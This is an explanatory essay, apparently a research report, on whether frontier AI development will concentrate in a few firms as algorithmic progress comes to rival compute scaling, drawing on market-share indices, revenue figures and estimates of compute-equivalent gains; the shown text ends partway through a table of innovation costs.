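# Will frontier AI concentrate in a few firms if new algorithms come to matter more than scale?

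## What would it mean for frontier AI to concentrate, and why did scaling push it that way?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In 2026 most are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and other data and can then write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best known are OpenAI's GPT series (used in ChatGPT), Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. Few firms make frontier models. Whether that number grows or shrinks affects what customers pay, how hard the firms race each other, and how many companies a government has to watch.

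Making such a model starts with training, in which computers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit the data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI models, estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, took about 10^25 FLOP. It puts Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but labels that figure speculative. For several years, the most dependable way to get a better model was scaling, which means using more training compute and more data with broadly the same methods.

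Algorithmic progress is an improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. Researchers measure it as a compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines this gain as f(C), where an old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and a new method needs only C/f(C). If the old method takes 10^25 operations and the new one takes 2 × 10^24, the gain is 5. A firm can then train the same model with a fifth of the compute, or it can use the full 10^25 operations and get a model that would have needed 5 × 10^25 with the old method, provided the gain holds at that size. The gain is written as a function of C because it can change with scale. Some innovations might double efficiency in a small training run and multiply it by ten in a huge one. These scale-dependent algorithms are worth most to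 firms that can afford the huge run.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after Grok 4 and which performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI's own estimates for the two models put it closer to an eighth. Outsiders are guessing at the compute used for both models, and the comparison attributes everything OpenAI did differently to "algorithms", including its use of data, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

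### Three things people mean by concentration

Frontier AI could concentrate in at least three ways: only a few firms may be able to build frontier models, a few firms may earn most of the revenue, or one firm may hold a lasting lead. These don't always occur together. Ten companies could have models of nearly equal quality while two of them collect almost all the money, and those two could swap the technical lead every few months. Arguments about whether AI is concentrating often go wrong because one side cites the number of capable models and the other cites sales.

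The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief of June 2026, counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Most of the 47 are far behind the leaders. The brief also defines an "AI Economic Frontier", a line that joins the best model available at each price. The number of developers with a model on that line rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and models stay on it for only a few months. An earlier version of the work, *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025), found that cheaper or better models displaced about 30% of those on the line every month. This definition of the frontier is generous, because a cheap model of middling ability qualifies if no other model at its price is better.

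The list is much shorter when models are ranked by capability alone, with three firms in the lead and another half a dozen within a year of them. Every model that set a new record on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines more than 50 tests, between March 2023 and the summer of 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In Epoch AI's table for early August 2026, the record was 162 points. The next firms were Moonshot (157) and Alibaba (156), both Chinese, then DeepSeek, Meta and xAI (all about 154) and Z.ai (152), also Chinese. The eight points between the record and the firms at 154 are about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight months apart. Epoch AI also found in 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained numbers for anyone to run, trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points, or about four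 months.

Ordinary users would have trouble telling some of these apart. Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and its ratings work like chess ratings. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other in March 2026. Under the standard formula, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer 53% of the time.

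Revenue looks quite different. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put Anthropic's revenue at $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026 and OpenAI's at over $40 billion, in an industry of roughly $175 to $200 billion. Anthropic's figure is somewhat inflated by comparison, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share. Even so, no other firm whose main business is making models had passed $1 billion a year in the most recent figures. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what Anthropic and OpenAI do, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, put Anthropic at $81 billion and OpenAI at about $70 billion by late November, and called the frontier "a two-horse race".

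GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for 352 days from March 2023, and no model or firm has held the lead for as long since. None of the 17 later leaders lasted 100 days, and the median was about seven weeks. The lead passes between firms less often than that, because a model also loses its place when its own maker releases a better one. Between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI had three unbroken spells at the top, each of six to seven months, and Google DeepMind interrupted twice, for less than a month each time. Some of the leads are also too small for the index to measure reliably. Two of Epoch AI's own tables from mid-2026 put GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in opposite orders, less than a point apart.

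### One index, several answers

Economists and competition authorities usually summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. Five firms with shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent give 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives larger firms disproportionate weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 4.4 in this example. United States agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

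Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for the whole AI supply chain, including models. The table shows these figures alongside one for revenue, calculated by applying the same formula to the numbers from You and Bye.

| What the shares measure | Period | HHI | Equivalent number of equal participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage on OpenRouter, by provider (Akimitsu) | 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
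| Frontier models released, by developer (Akimitsu) | 2025 | about 490 | about 20 |
| Frontier models released, by country (Akimitsu) | January to July 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Revenue, counting only Anthropic and OpenAI (from You and Bye) | mid-2026 | at least 1,450 to 1,900 | at most 5 to 7 |

The rows can support opposite conclusions about how competitive the market is because they measure shares of different things. The developer figure counts releases, using a broad sample of 164 models in 2025, and gives a record-breaking model the same weight as a mediocre one. It shows that the equivalent of about twenty organisations can produce a respectable large model, but little about who leads. The country figure uses the same releases but combines all the firms in each country, which raises the index because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. Its latest value is provisional and rests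 on only 23 models. But the 2025 shares, 48% for China and 41% for the United States, alone give an index of about 4,000, so concentration by country is high even without the latest value.

OpenRouter is a service through which programmers send requests to models from many suppliers, so its customers can generally switch between them. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of its traffic in July 2026, while Chinese firms' revenue was a small fraction of the American leaders'. The usage index is a poor guide to earnings because cheap models can carry a lot of traffic without bringing in much money, and companies that buy Claude or ChatGPT directly don't appear in the data. The revenue index is also flawed, because the industry total includes many companies that sell products built on models but don't train any. Counting only firms that train frontier models would raise the index, but nobody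 can say by how much because Google does not report its model revenue separately.

The capability ranking and the revenue shares are the most useful of these measures for judging whether new algorithms spread frontier AI across more firms. Several firms are close behind the leaders in capability, but two firms have so far earned most of the revenue.

### How scaling favours few firms

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives the standard economic account of why frontier AI tends to concentrate. A firm pays a large sum once to train a model, however many people use it, and a much smaller one-off sum to adapt it to a particular job. Answering each request then costs relatively little. If training costs $1 billion, each subscriber has to cover $100 of it when there are ten million subscribers, and $10 when there are a hundred million. These economies of scale let the larger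 seller charge less, or charge the same and put the difference into its next model. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can correct prose, plan a holiday, find errors in software and give health advice, which spreads the training cost over customers in many industries.

Many industries have high fixed costs, but in AI those costs rose unusually fast. Korinek and Vipra report that the compute in frontier models had grown about fourfold a year for 15 years, and that spending on it had roughly tripled each year. Firms were willing to pay because researchers had found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between training compute and model performance. A company could estimate in advance how much a bigger run would improve its model, so an enormous outlay looked less like a gamble on research and more like building a factory. A new firm could then make up for a late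 start by spending more. xAI began in March 2023 and had a model in the top three within 17 months, and Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the market was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts". Those amounts have become very large. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's securities filing, which EconoTimes summarised in *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing.

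Data and talent also push frontier AI toward concentration. Large technology companies own data that others cannot collect, such as email and video. Skilled researchers like to work where the computing power is, so an entrant has to pay a premium to hire them away.

Firms can still compete hard for a while, but Korinek and Vipra worry that the market will then "tip" toward one or a few of them. In the early years of online platforms, many firms entered and sold at a loss, each hoping to outlast the others. Most eventually left because they couldn't sustain the losses, and the one or few that remained raised their profits. AI in 2024 resembled that early stage, with prices that barely covered the cost of answering requests and left little to pay for training. The resemblance is only partial, because a social network becomes more useful to each member as others join, whereas a ChatGPT user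 gains almost nothing directly from other ChatGPT users. But AI does share the platforms' cost structure, their users' reluctance to switch and, to a lesser degree, the extra training data that users generate. Korinek and Vipra also see a force toward tipping that platforms lacked, because AI firms can use a good model to speed up work on the next one.

How many firms can stay at the frontier depends on the size of the market relative to the cost of keeping up. If customers pay $100 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and keeping up costs each firm $20 billion a year, there is room for five firms. If it costs $50 billion, there is room for two. Korinek and Vipra would not predict whether the market or the cost would grow faster, and so far both have grown very quickly. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $2.1 billion a year at the start of 2024 to $105 billion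 in August 2026. That growth let the leaders pay costs that would have seemed absurd in 2023, and it may explain why weaker firms have not yet been forced out. Computing power is not fully concentrated either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google's lab and Meta's lab together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Scaling has pushed the industry strongly towards a few firms, and revenue is clearly concentrated, but rapid entry has so far kept the number of capable developers from shrinking.

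### The question

This reasoning assumes that progress comes mainly from bigger training runs. Let C be a firm's training compute and A the compute-equivalent gain of its methods over a fixed older method. The firm's model then performs as well as one trained with the older method on A × C compute. Doubling either C or A doubles that product. A firm can raise C by spending money on a larger run, or raise A by spending it on research, if the research works.

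Suppose the next dollar now buys more progress through new methods than through larger training runs, because it raises A by a larger percentage than it would raise C. Scale could still be a condition of entry. Research might be the better use of additional money even if no model trained with fewer than, say, 10^25 operations could compete. The change might help a small team whose idea makes up for computers it can't afford. It might equally help the firms that already have the computers, because they can apply any idea, including other people's, to the largest run and sell the result to the most customers. The effect could also differ between the three kinds of concentration. For example, more firms might be able to build frontier models without any more of them earning a living from it.

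## Has AI progress shifted from scaling to new algorithms?

The best-known claim that AI progress has shifted from scaling to new algorithms comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start a small research company, Safe Superintelligence. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies had a method they trusted and spent their money on larger and larger training runs. He thought the age of scaling was ending and the field was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", partly because the supply of text to train on is finite and partly because the runs were already so big. Making them a hundred times bigger would help, but he didn't believe it would transform what models can do.

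Sutskever said that research still needs some compute, though probably not the largest amount anyone has. He pointed out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was developed in 2017 using at most 64 chips for any one experiment. He also granted that more compute helps a firm that wants to build the very best system, especially while every firm uses similar methods. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion, far less than its largest rivals had to spend, so he had a commercial reason to hope that ideas would matter more. His view of what will work next is a researcher's judgement, and he gave no measurements to support it.

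### How fast do methods improve?

Existing measurements compare how much compute models from different dates needed to reach the same result. One method picks a level of capability, such as a test score, and tracks how quickly the least training compute used to reach it falls. Another fits a statistical model to many AI models, relating capability to compute and release date. A February 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter collected estimates for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The estimates of how much the compute needed for the same result falls each year range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300.

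Much of that spread comes from limited data. Each model in such a study needs a release date, a capability score and a figure for training compute, but companies rarely publish the compute figure. Tests also stop distinguishing between models as scores approach full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoided that problem by putting many tests on one scale, and its estimate was higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. With the first method, researchers often have to fit a line to a handful of points, and one such line implies an implausible 30,000-fold improvement a year. The statistical method uses more data but needs stronger assumptions. A common one is that all labs have equally good methods at any given date. This is false, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for it could make one estimate of progress as much as nine times slower.

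Both methods also largely miss post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a pretrained model to reason, write software and follow instructions. Too few companies publish how much compute they use for it.

Even with complete records, a company's estimate of its algorithmic progress would depend on the scale at which it measured the gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and its next with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the yearly gain is about 3.3. The company could instead measure the gain at the 2025 scale, by training a model with the new methods and 10^25 operations. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, the gain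 is 2.5. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning that the gain they provide varies with the amount of computation used in training.

The Epoch AI essay puts the rate at about 10× a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and warns that this guess might change from one day to the next. The lower part of that range is based partly on a comparison between two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3. They took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a rate of 2× to 5× a year within OpenAI's own models.

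This interval is too wide to tell whether algorithms have overtaken scale. Korinek and Vipra put the growth of compute in frontier models at about fourfold a year. Scaling at that pace contributes more than better methods if methods improve twofold a year, but much less if they improve fiftyfold.

### Better algorithms or better data?

A rate of 10 times a year is also hard to explain by what researchers have invented. At that rate, efficiency would have risen a millionfold in the almost six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two designs don't look different enough for that. One likely explanation, according to the Epoch AI essay, is better data. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter them heavily and add synthetic data, which is text written by other models, often aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Distillation, training a model on the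 outputs of a stronger one, can save a lot of compute by itself. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the stronger model's ability and took about 3% as much compute to train.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure separately how much better data and better model recipes had helped. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 training operations, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they were equivalent to a roughly 44-fold increase in compute over six years, or a little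 under twofold a year.

That is far below 10 times a year, but the experiment left out post-training, synthetic data and anything the companies keep private. Its largest runs were also only about a ten-millionth the size of a frontier run. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. They also argue that many design improvements have been valuable mainly because they keep training stable across huge numbers of chips, which makes very large runs possible, and that this benefit would hardly show up in an experiment with small models.

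Whether progress comes from new algorithms or better data matters a good deal for concentration, because good data usually costs money, while a new algorithm can be a page of mathematics. Surge AI, which sells training data, had passed $1 billion in revenue by 2025, and according to the Epoch AI essay, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data. So even if progress depends less on the size of the training run, it might still depend on data that small teams can't afford.

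### The evidence for scale

The strongest evidence against the shift comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They assembled 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025, with an estimate of each one's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Their "secret sauce" means whatever lets one developer get more out of the same compute than others do. They then fitted this equation:

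ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c · log(c) + δ_t + ν_j + ε

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, which allows for scores flattening out near zero and near full marks. Training compute, c, is calculated as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trained on. The term δ_t takes one value for each of three periods and captures progress that all developers share. The term ν_j captures the developer's secret sauce, with separate values for ten major developers and for three groups of smaller ones. The remainder, ε, is specific to the individual model.

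In the fitted equation, ten times more compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which would take a model's score from 50% to about 69%. Mertens and colleagues use this slope to express the other terms as amounts of compute. At equal compute, models from the last period had log-odds about 0.69 higher than models from the first, the same gain as from 7.5 times more compute. That shared gain built up between early 2023 and late 2024, so it is equivalent to multiplying compute by a little over three each year, well inside Epoch AI's interval.

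Training compute at the frontier grew far more, rising by a factor of nearly 5,000 among the top-scoring models. On a logarithmic scale, 5,000 is 3.7 and 7.5 is 0.9, so compute makes up about four-fifths of the two combined. Mertens and colleagues do the full calculation, including developer and model effects, for the best models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They find that compute explains 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, and they summarise the frontier result as 80 to 90%. In a separate calculation, scaling alone accounts for the whole improvement between the two models. They conclude that no firm or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to compute.

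The same data suggest that compute matters less below the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in performance. The developer's identity explains 14 to 34%, depending on which models are included, and differences between individual models explain a large share. Microsoft got about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. Microsoft's figure may owe a lot to its Phi models, which are small and learned largely from synthetic data. Within a single firm, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. The compute that major developers needed for a modest score of 15%, adjusted for lucky guesses, fell by a factor of 50, or nearly 8,000 with small developers included.

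So new methods made it much cheaper to match existing performance, but the firms setting records mostly did so with more compute. This fits the industry described in the previous section, which has dozens of capable developers and very few leaders.

The frontier result is less certain than a sample of 809 models would suggest, because it depends on the few at the top. The comparison starts with Llama 2 70B, although the much stronger GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, so it probably overstates how fast compute grew at the frontier. It ends with GPT-4.5, whose training compute is an outside estimate because OpenAI has never published the figure. Most of the analysis also relies on a single exam. When Mertens and colleagues repeated it on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, compute still explained about three-quarters of frontier performance. Methods mattered somewhat more on that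 test. The shared gain was 11 times instead of 7.5, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models was 186 times instead of 41.

### Anthropic's account of 2026

On December 4, 2026, twenty months after those data end, Anthropic described its own progress in nearly opposite terms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training (Kaplan, 2026). He was responding to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Kaplan was also the lead author of the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous, so he is unlikely to underrate compute.

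According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosures, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a weaker model from 2025, is 5 × 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, a threshold that some American laws use to decide which models to regulate.

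The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, which may be the models that matter here. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training costs on the forum LessWrong, made this point in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic's statement would still be true if its largest models, Mythos and Fable, had exceeded 10^26, and Nesov guesses that they did. In the same thread, backslashN reports Anthropic's clarification that the totals include post-training, which rules out the suspicion that the company had omitted a large share of the compute. But Anthropic hasn't published compute for each model, so outsiders can't tell how much its best models used.

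The loss figures can be compared with Anthropic's internal capability index, which, like Epoch AI's, combines many tests. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so their losses are comparable only within each company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 |
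| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

OpenAI's o1 predicted text no better than GPT-4o before post-training, but scored 15.5 points higher afterward. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. OpenAI used it to teach o1 to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since such "reasoning models" appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

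Some of this progress also came from scaling. Reinforcement learning was a new method for this purpose, but companies then scaled it up, and it uses a lot of compute because the model has to generate all those attempts. Reasoning models also use more compute every time they answer a question. In a late-2026 comment on the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist noted that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. He suggests that Anthropic sped up because it began using the same large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If he is right, part of what looks like a new age of research is a second round of scaling, applied to a different stage of training.

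Pretraining progress has sped up too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The faster decline could come from better methods, better data or larger training runs, and OpenAI hasn't said how much compute each model took. OpenAI also measures loss on its own code, so part of the improvement may be specific to programming. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Radar Digital's summary of the same research, notes that capability scores haven't accelerated nearly as much.

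### Can both accounts be right?

They can, for the most part. Algorithms' share of progress depends on how fast compute grows as well as on how fast methods improve. Suppose methods improve tenfold every year. In a year when training compute also grows tenfold, each contributes half of the progress. In a year when compute only doubles, compute's share drops to 23%, because log 2 is 0.30 and log 20 is 1.30. Algorithms' share rises to 77%, even though methods improved no faster than before. Mertens and colleagues studied a period in which firms were rapidly enlarging their training runs. The Epoch AI essay observes that capabilities then kept improving for a year without much growth in training compute, and Anthropic's figures suggest that many of its 2026 models fit the same pattern.

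Using GPT-4.5 as the last frontier model also makes scale look more important. It was OpenAI's biggest bet on pretraining, and Mertens and colleagues find it inefficient by OpenAI's standards. o1 came out two months earlier and scored 5.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. Had the comparison ended with o1, compute would probably have explained less of the gain. Mertens and colleagues also calculate training compute as parameters times text, a formula that suits pretraining but was not meant to capture long reinforcement learning. Their data therefore could not have shown a shift to reinforcement learning well, even if they had run to 2026.

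The samples also differ. Mertens and colleagues relied on public estimates for many developers, while Kaplan can see exactly what Anthropic spent on each run. His evidence is therefore better for Anthropic but of little use for other firms. He also uses "algorithmic progress" to mean nearly anything that improves a model without a larger run, which would include data Anthropic paid for.

Overall, the evidence supports a shift since about late 2024. The size of the training run now explains less of the difference between a new frontier model and the one before it, though it still explains some. When Anthropic put Opus 5.5 and the larger Fable 5.2 through post-training together, Fable came out two points ahead. The evidence that new algorithms in the narrow sense have become the main source of progress is weaker, because better data and more reinforcement learning account for an unknown part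 of the gain.

### Spending on compute keeps rising

Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on compute is still growing quickly, whereas one would expect it to level off if firms needed less compute. In November 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, also by Josh You, reports that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

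By a rough calculation, a single training run is now a small part of a leading firm's total bill. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 to $3 an hour, it would cost $140 million to $210 million, or about 2% of Anthropic's bill of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter.

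The other 98% goes to serving customers, training other models, generating synthetic data and running experiments. Kaplan played down the size of training runs, but in the same post he called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. You's spending estimates don't separate research from serving customers, and the number of customers has also grown enormously, so we can't tell from them how much of the increase went to searching for better methods.

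## Does inventing algorithms still take enormous computing power?

Leading firms pay for far more computing than the final training runs of their models need. If much of the rest goes to searching for better methods, a shift from scaling to invention would not necessarily help small firms. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, and 22.6% and 12.3% at two far smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. These totals exclude the computing used to serve customers.

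The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went on final runs. MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish their R&D computing bills, $141 million and $216 million for a year, when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They didn't publish the cost of each run, so Denain and Wu calculated it from the number of operations:

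cost = FLOP / (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assumed that chips ran at 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining, and at less in reinforcement learning, and that each chip cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. They then drew thousands of random combinations of these values to get a range of estimates. They matched each year of spending to models released a quarter later, since firms pay for research before they release anything.

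Three cases are weak evidence, and the estimates for them have wide ranges. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, one of which might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without them, the share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier should put more of their compute into final runs, because they can copy what the leaders found to work. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. The shares also measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so research accounts for a smaller share of the computing operations than of the money. Besides experiments, the other 77 to 90% includes generating synthetic data and training models that were never released. Experiments are probably a large part of the spending, but nobody outside these companies can say how large.

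### When small tests mislead

A small firm could avoid most of that spending if every new method saved the same proportion of compute at every model size, because it could then test ideas on tiny models and trust the results. But in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found that the savings from the most valuable methods of the past decade or so varied with model size. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of small sizes and compared how quickly each improved.

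In runs of about 10^15 operations, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to predict text equally well. At about 10^17 it needed 29 times as much, and if the trend continues the factor would have been about 77 at the scale of 2017, when the transformer appeared. Gundlach and colleagues describe each design with a curve of the form

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α are constants that they fitted for each design. They found α to be 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times more compute therefore cuts the removable loss by 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM. That is a small difference, but it compounds, and the transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time compute rises tenfold.

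They found one other change whose benefit depends strongly on scale. In 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Correcting the balance, a change known as Chinchilla after the researchers' model, makes almost no difference at 10^20 operations but reduces the operations needed by a factor of 3.7 at the computing budgets of 2023. Other improvements were small. Four later refinements to the transformer together gave a gain of 1.3 times, compared with the roughly 3.5 times expected from multiplying their individual gains.

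The first version of the paper put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 6,930-fold, and the abstract for a 2026 machine-learning conference still gives that number. The revised calculation gives 3,360-fold. Scale-dependent changes account for about 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

The models had only 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, so neither total was measured at frontier size. The final experiments took three days on eight old Nvidia chips. To reach the budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended the LSTM curve across about five orders of magnitude, an extrapolation that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls heroic. When they varied the difference between the two slopes by 25%, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little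 time learning how to scale LSTMs. I am much more confident in the finding that the gap widens than in any estimate of its size.

The widening gap also affects who benefits from a published idea. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, calculates the difference from the paper's earlier figures. A developer whose training runs kept pace with the frontier from 2017 to 2025 gained a factor of 21,400 from better algorithms, while one whose runs stayed at 10^18 operations gained a factor of 155.

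When an idea works better at larger scale, a lab running small tests can miss its value as well as benefit less from it. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts, a design that sends each piece of text through only a few of a model's many parts. Suppose it improves efficiency 1.1 times at 10^20 operations and 4 times at 10^25. On Nvidia H100 chips, with the speeds and prices used earlier for Anthropic's runs, a test at 10^20 costs about $200. On the transformer curve above, a 1.1-fold gain lowers the removable loss by less than 1%, which is easy to mistake for the effect of a luckier setting elsewhere in the run. A small lab could reasonably drop the idea, while a firm that tried it at 10^25 would see it cut the cost of a run from $20 million to $5 million.

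But the lab wouldn't need a run of 10^25 operations to notice the gain. If the gain grew steadily between Davidson's two points, it would be about 1.8 times at 10^22 operations, and a test of that size costs $14,000 to $21,000. Real gains may not grow so smoothly. Forethought cites two studies that both found the advantage of mixture-of-experts growing with compute, but one estimated it at 7 times with 10^22 operations and the other at 20 times with only 10^20.

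Small tests can also make ideas look better than they are. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said many ideas look good in small runs and then fail in large ones. A lab that can't afford the large runs has no way to tell which ideas will work at scale.

### What individual discoveries cost

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes an attempt to sort innovations by whether they help small models. The team tested several on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, a tenth of the original's size. Three that they expected to work at any scale gave a combined compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which saves memory and has become common in large models, gave no gain. According to the underlying paper, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the innovations the team had classed as scale-dependent did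 nothing for the small model or made it slightly worse.

The team tested only one size of model, so its classification relies on published literature. Multi-query attention is also an awkward example because it saves memory, which a test that measures only training loss would miss at any scale. Josephson's more useful argument is that leading labs can probably learn enough about each idea from trials on dozens or hundreds of H100s rather than a frontier run, but few independent researchers can afford even these smaller trials.

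In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added up the compute used to develop 36 innovations in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett counted the operations in all the experiments reported in the original publication. The table shows five of them, with rough costs that assume $2 to $3 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation. Experiments often use chips less efficiently than that, so the real costs could be a few times higher.

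| Innovation | Year | Operations (Barnett) | Approximate cost on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | under $100 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the transformer | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | about $1,000 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1 × 10^23 | $150,000 to $220,000 |
| Multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's memory-saving design | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | $220,000 to $330,000 |
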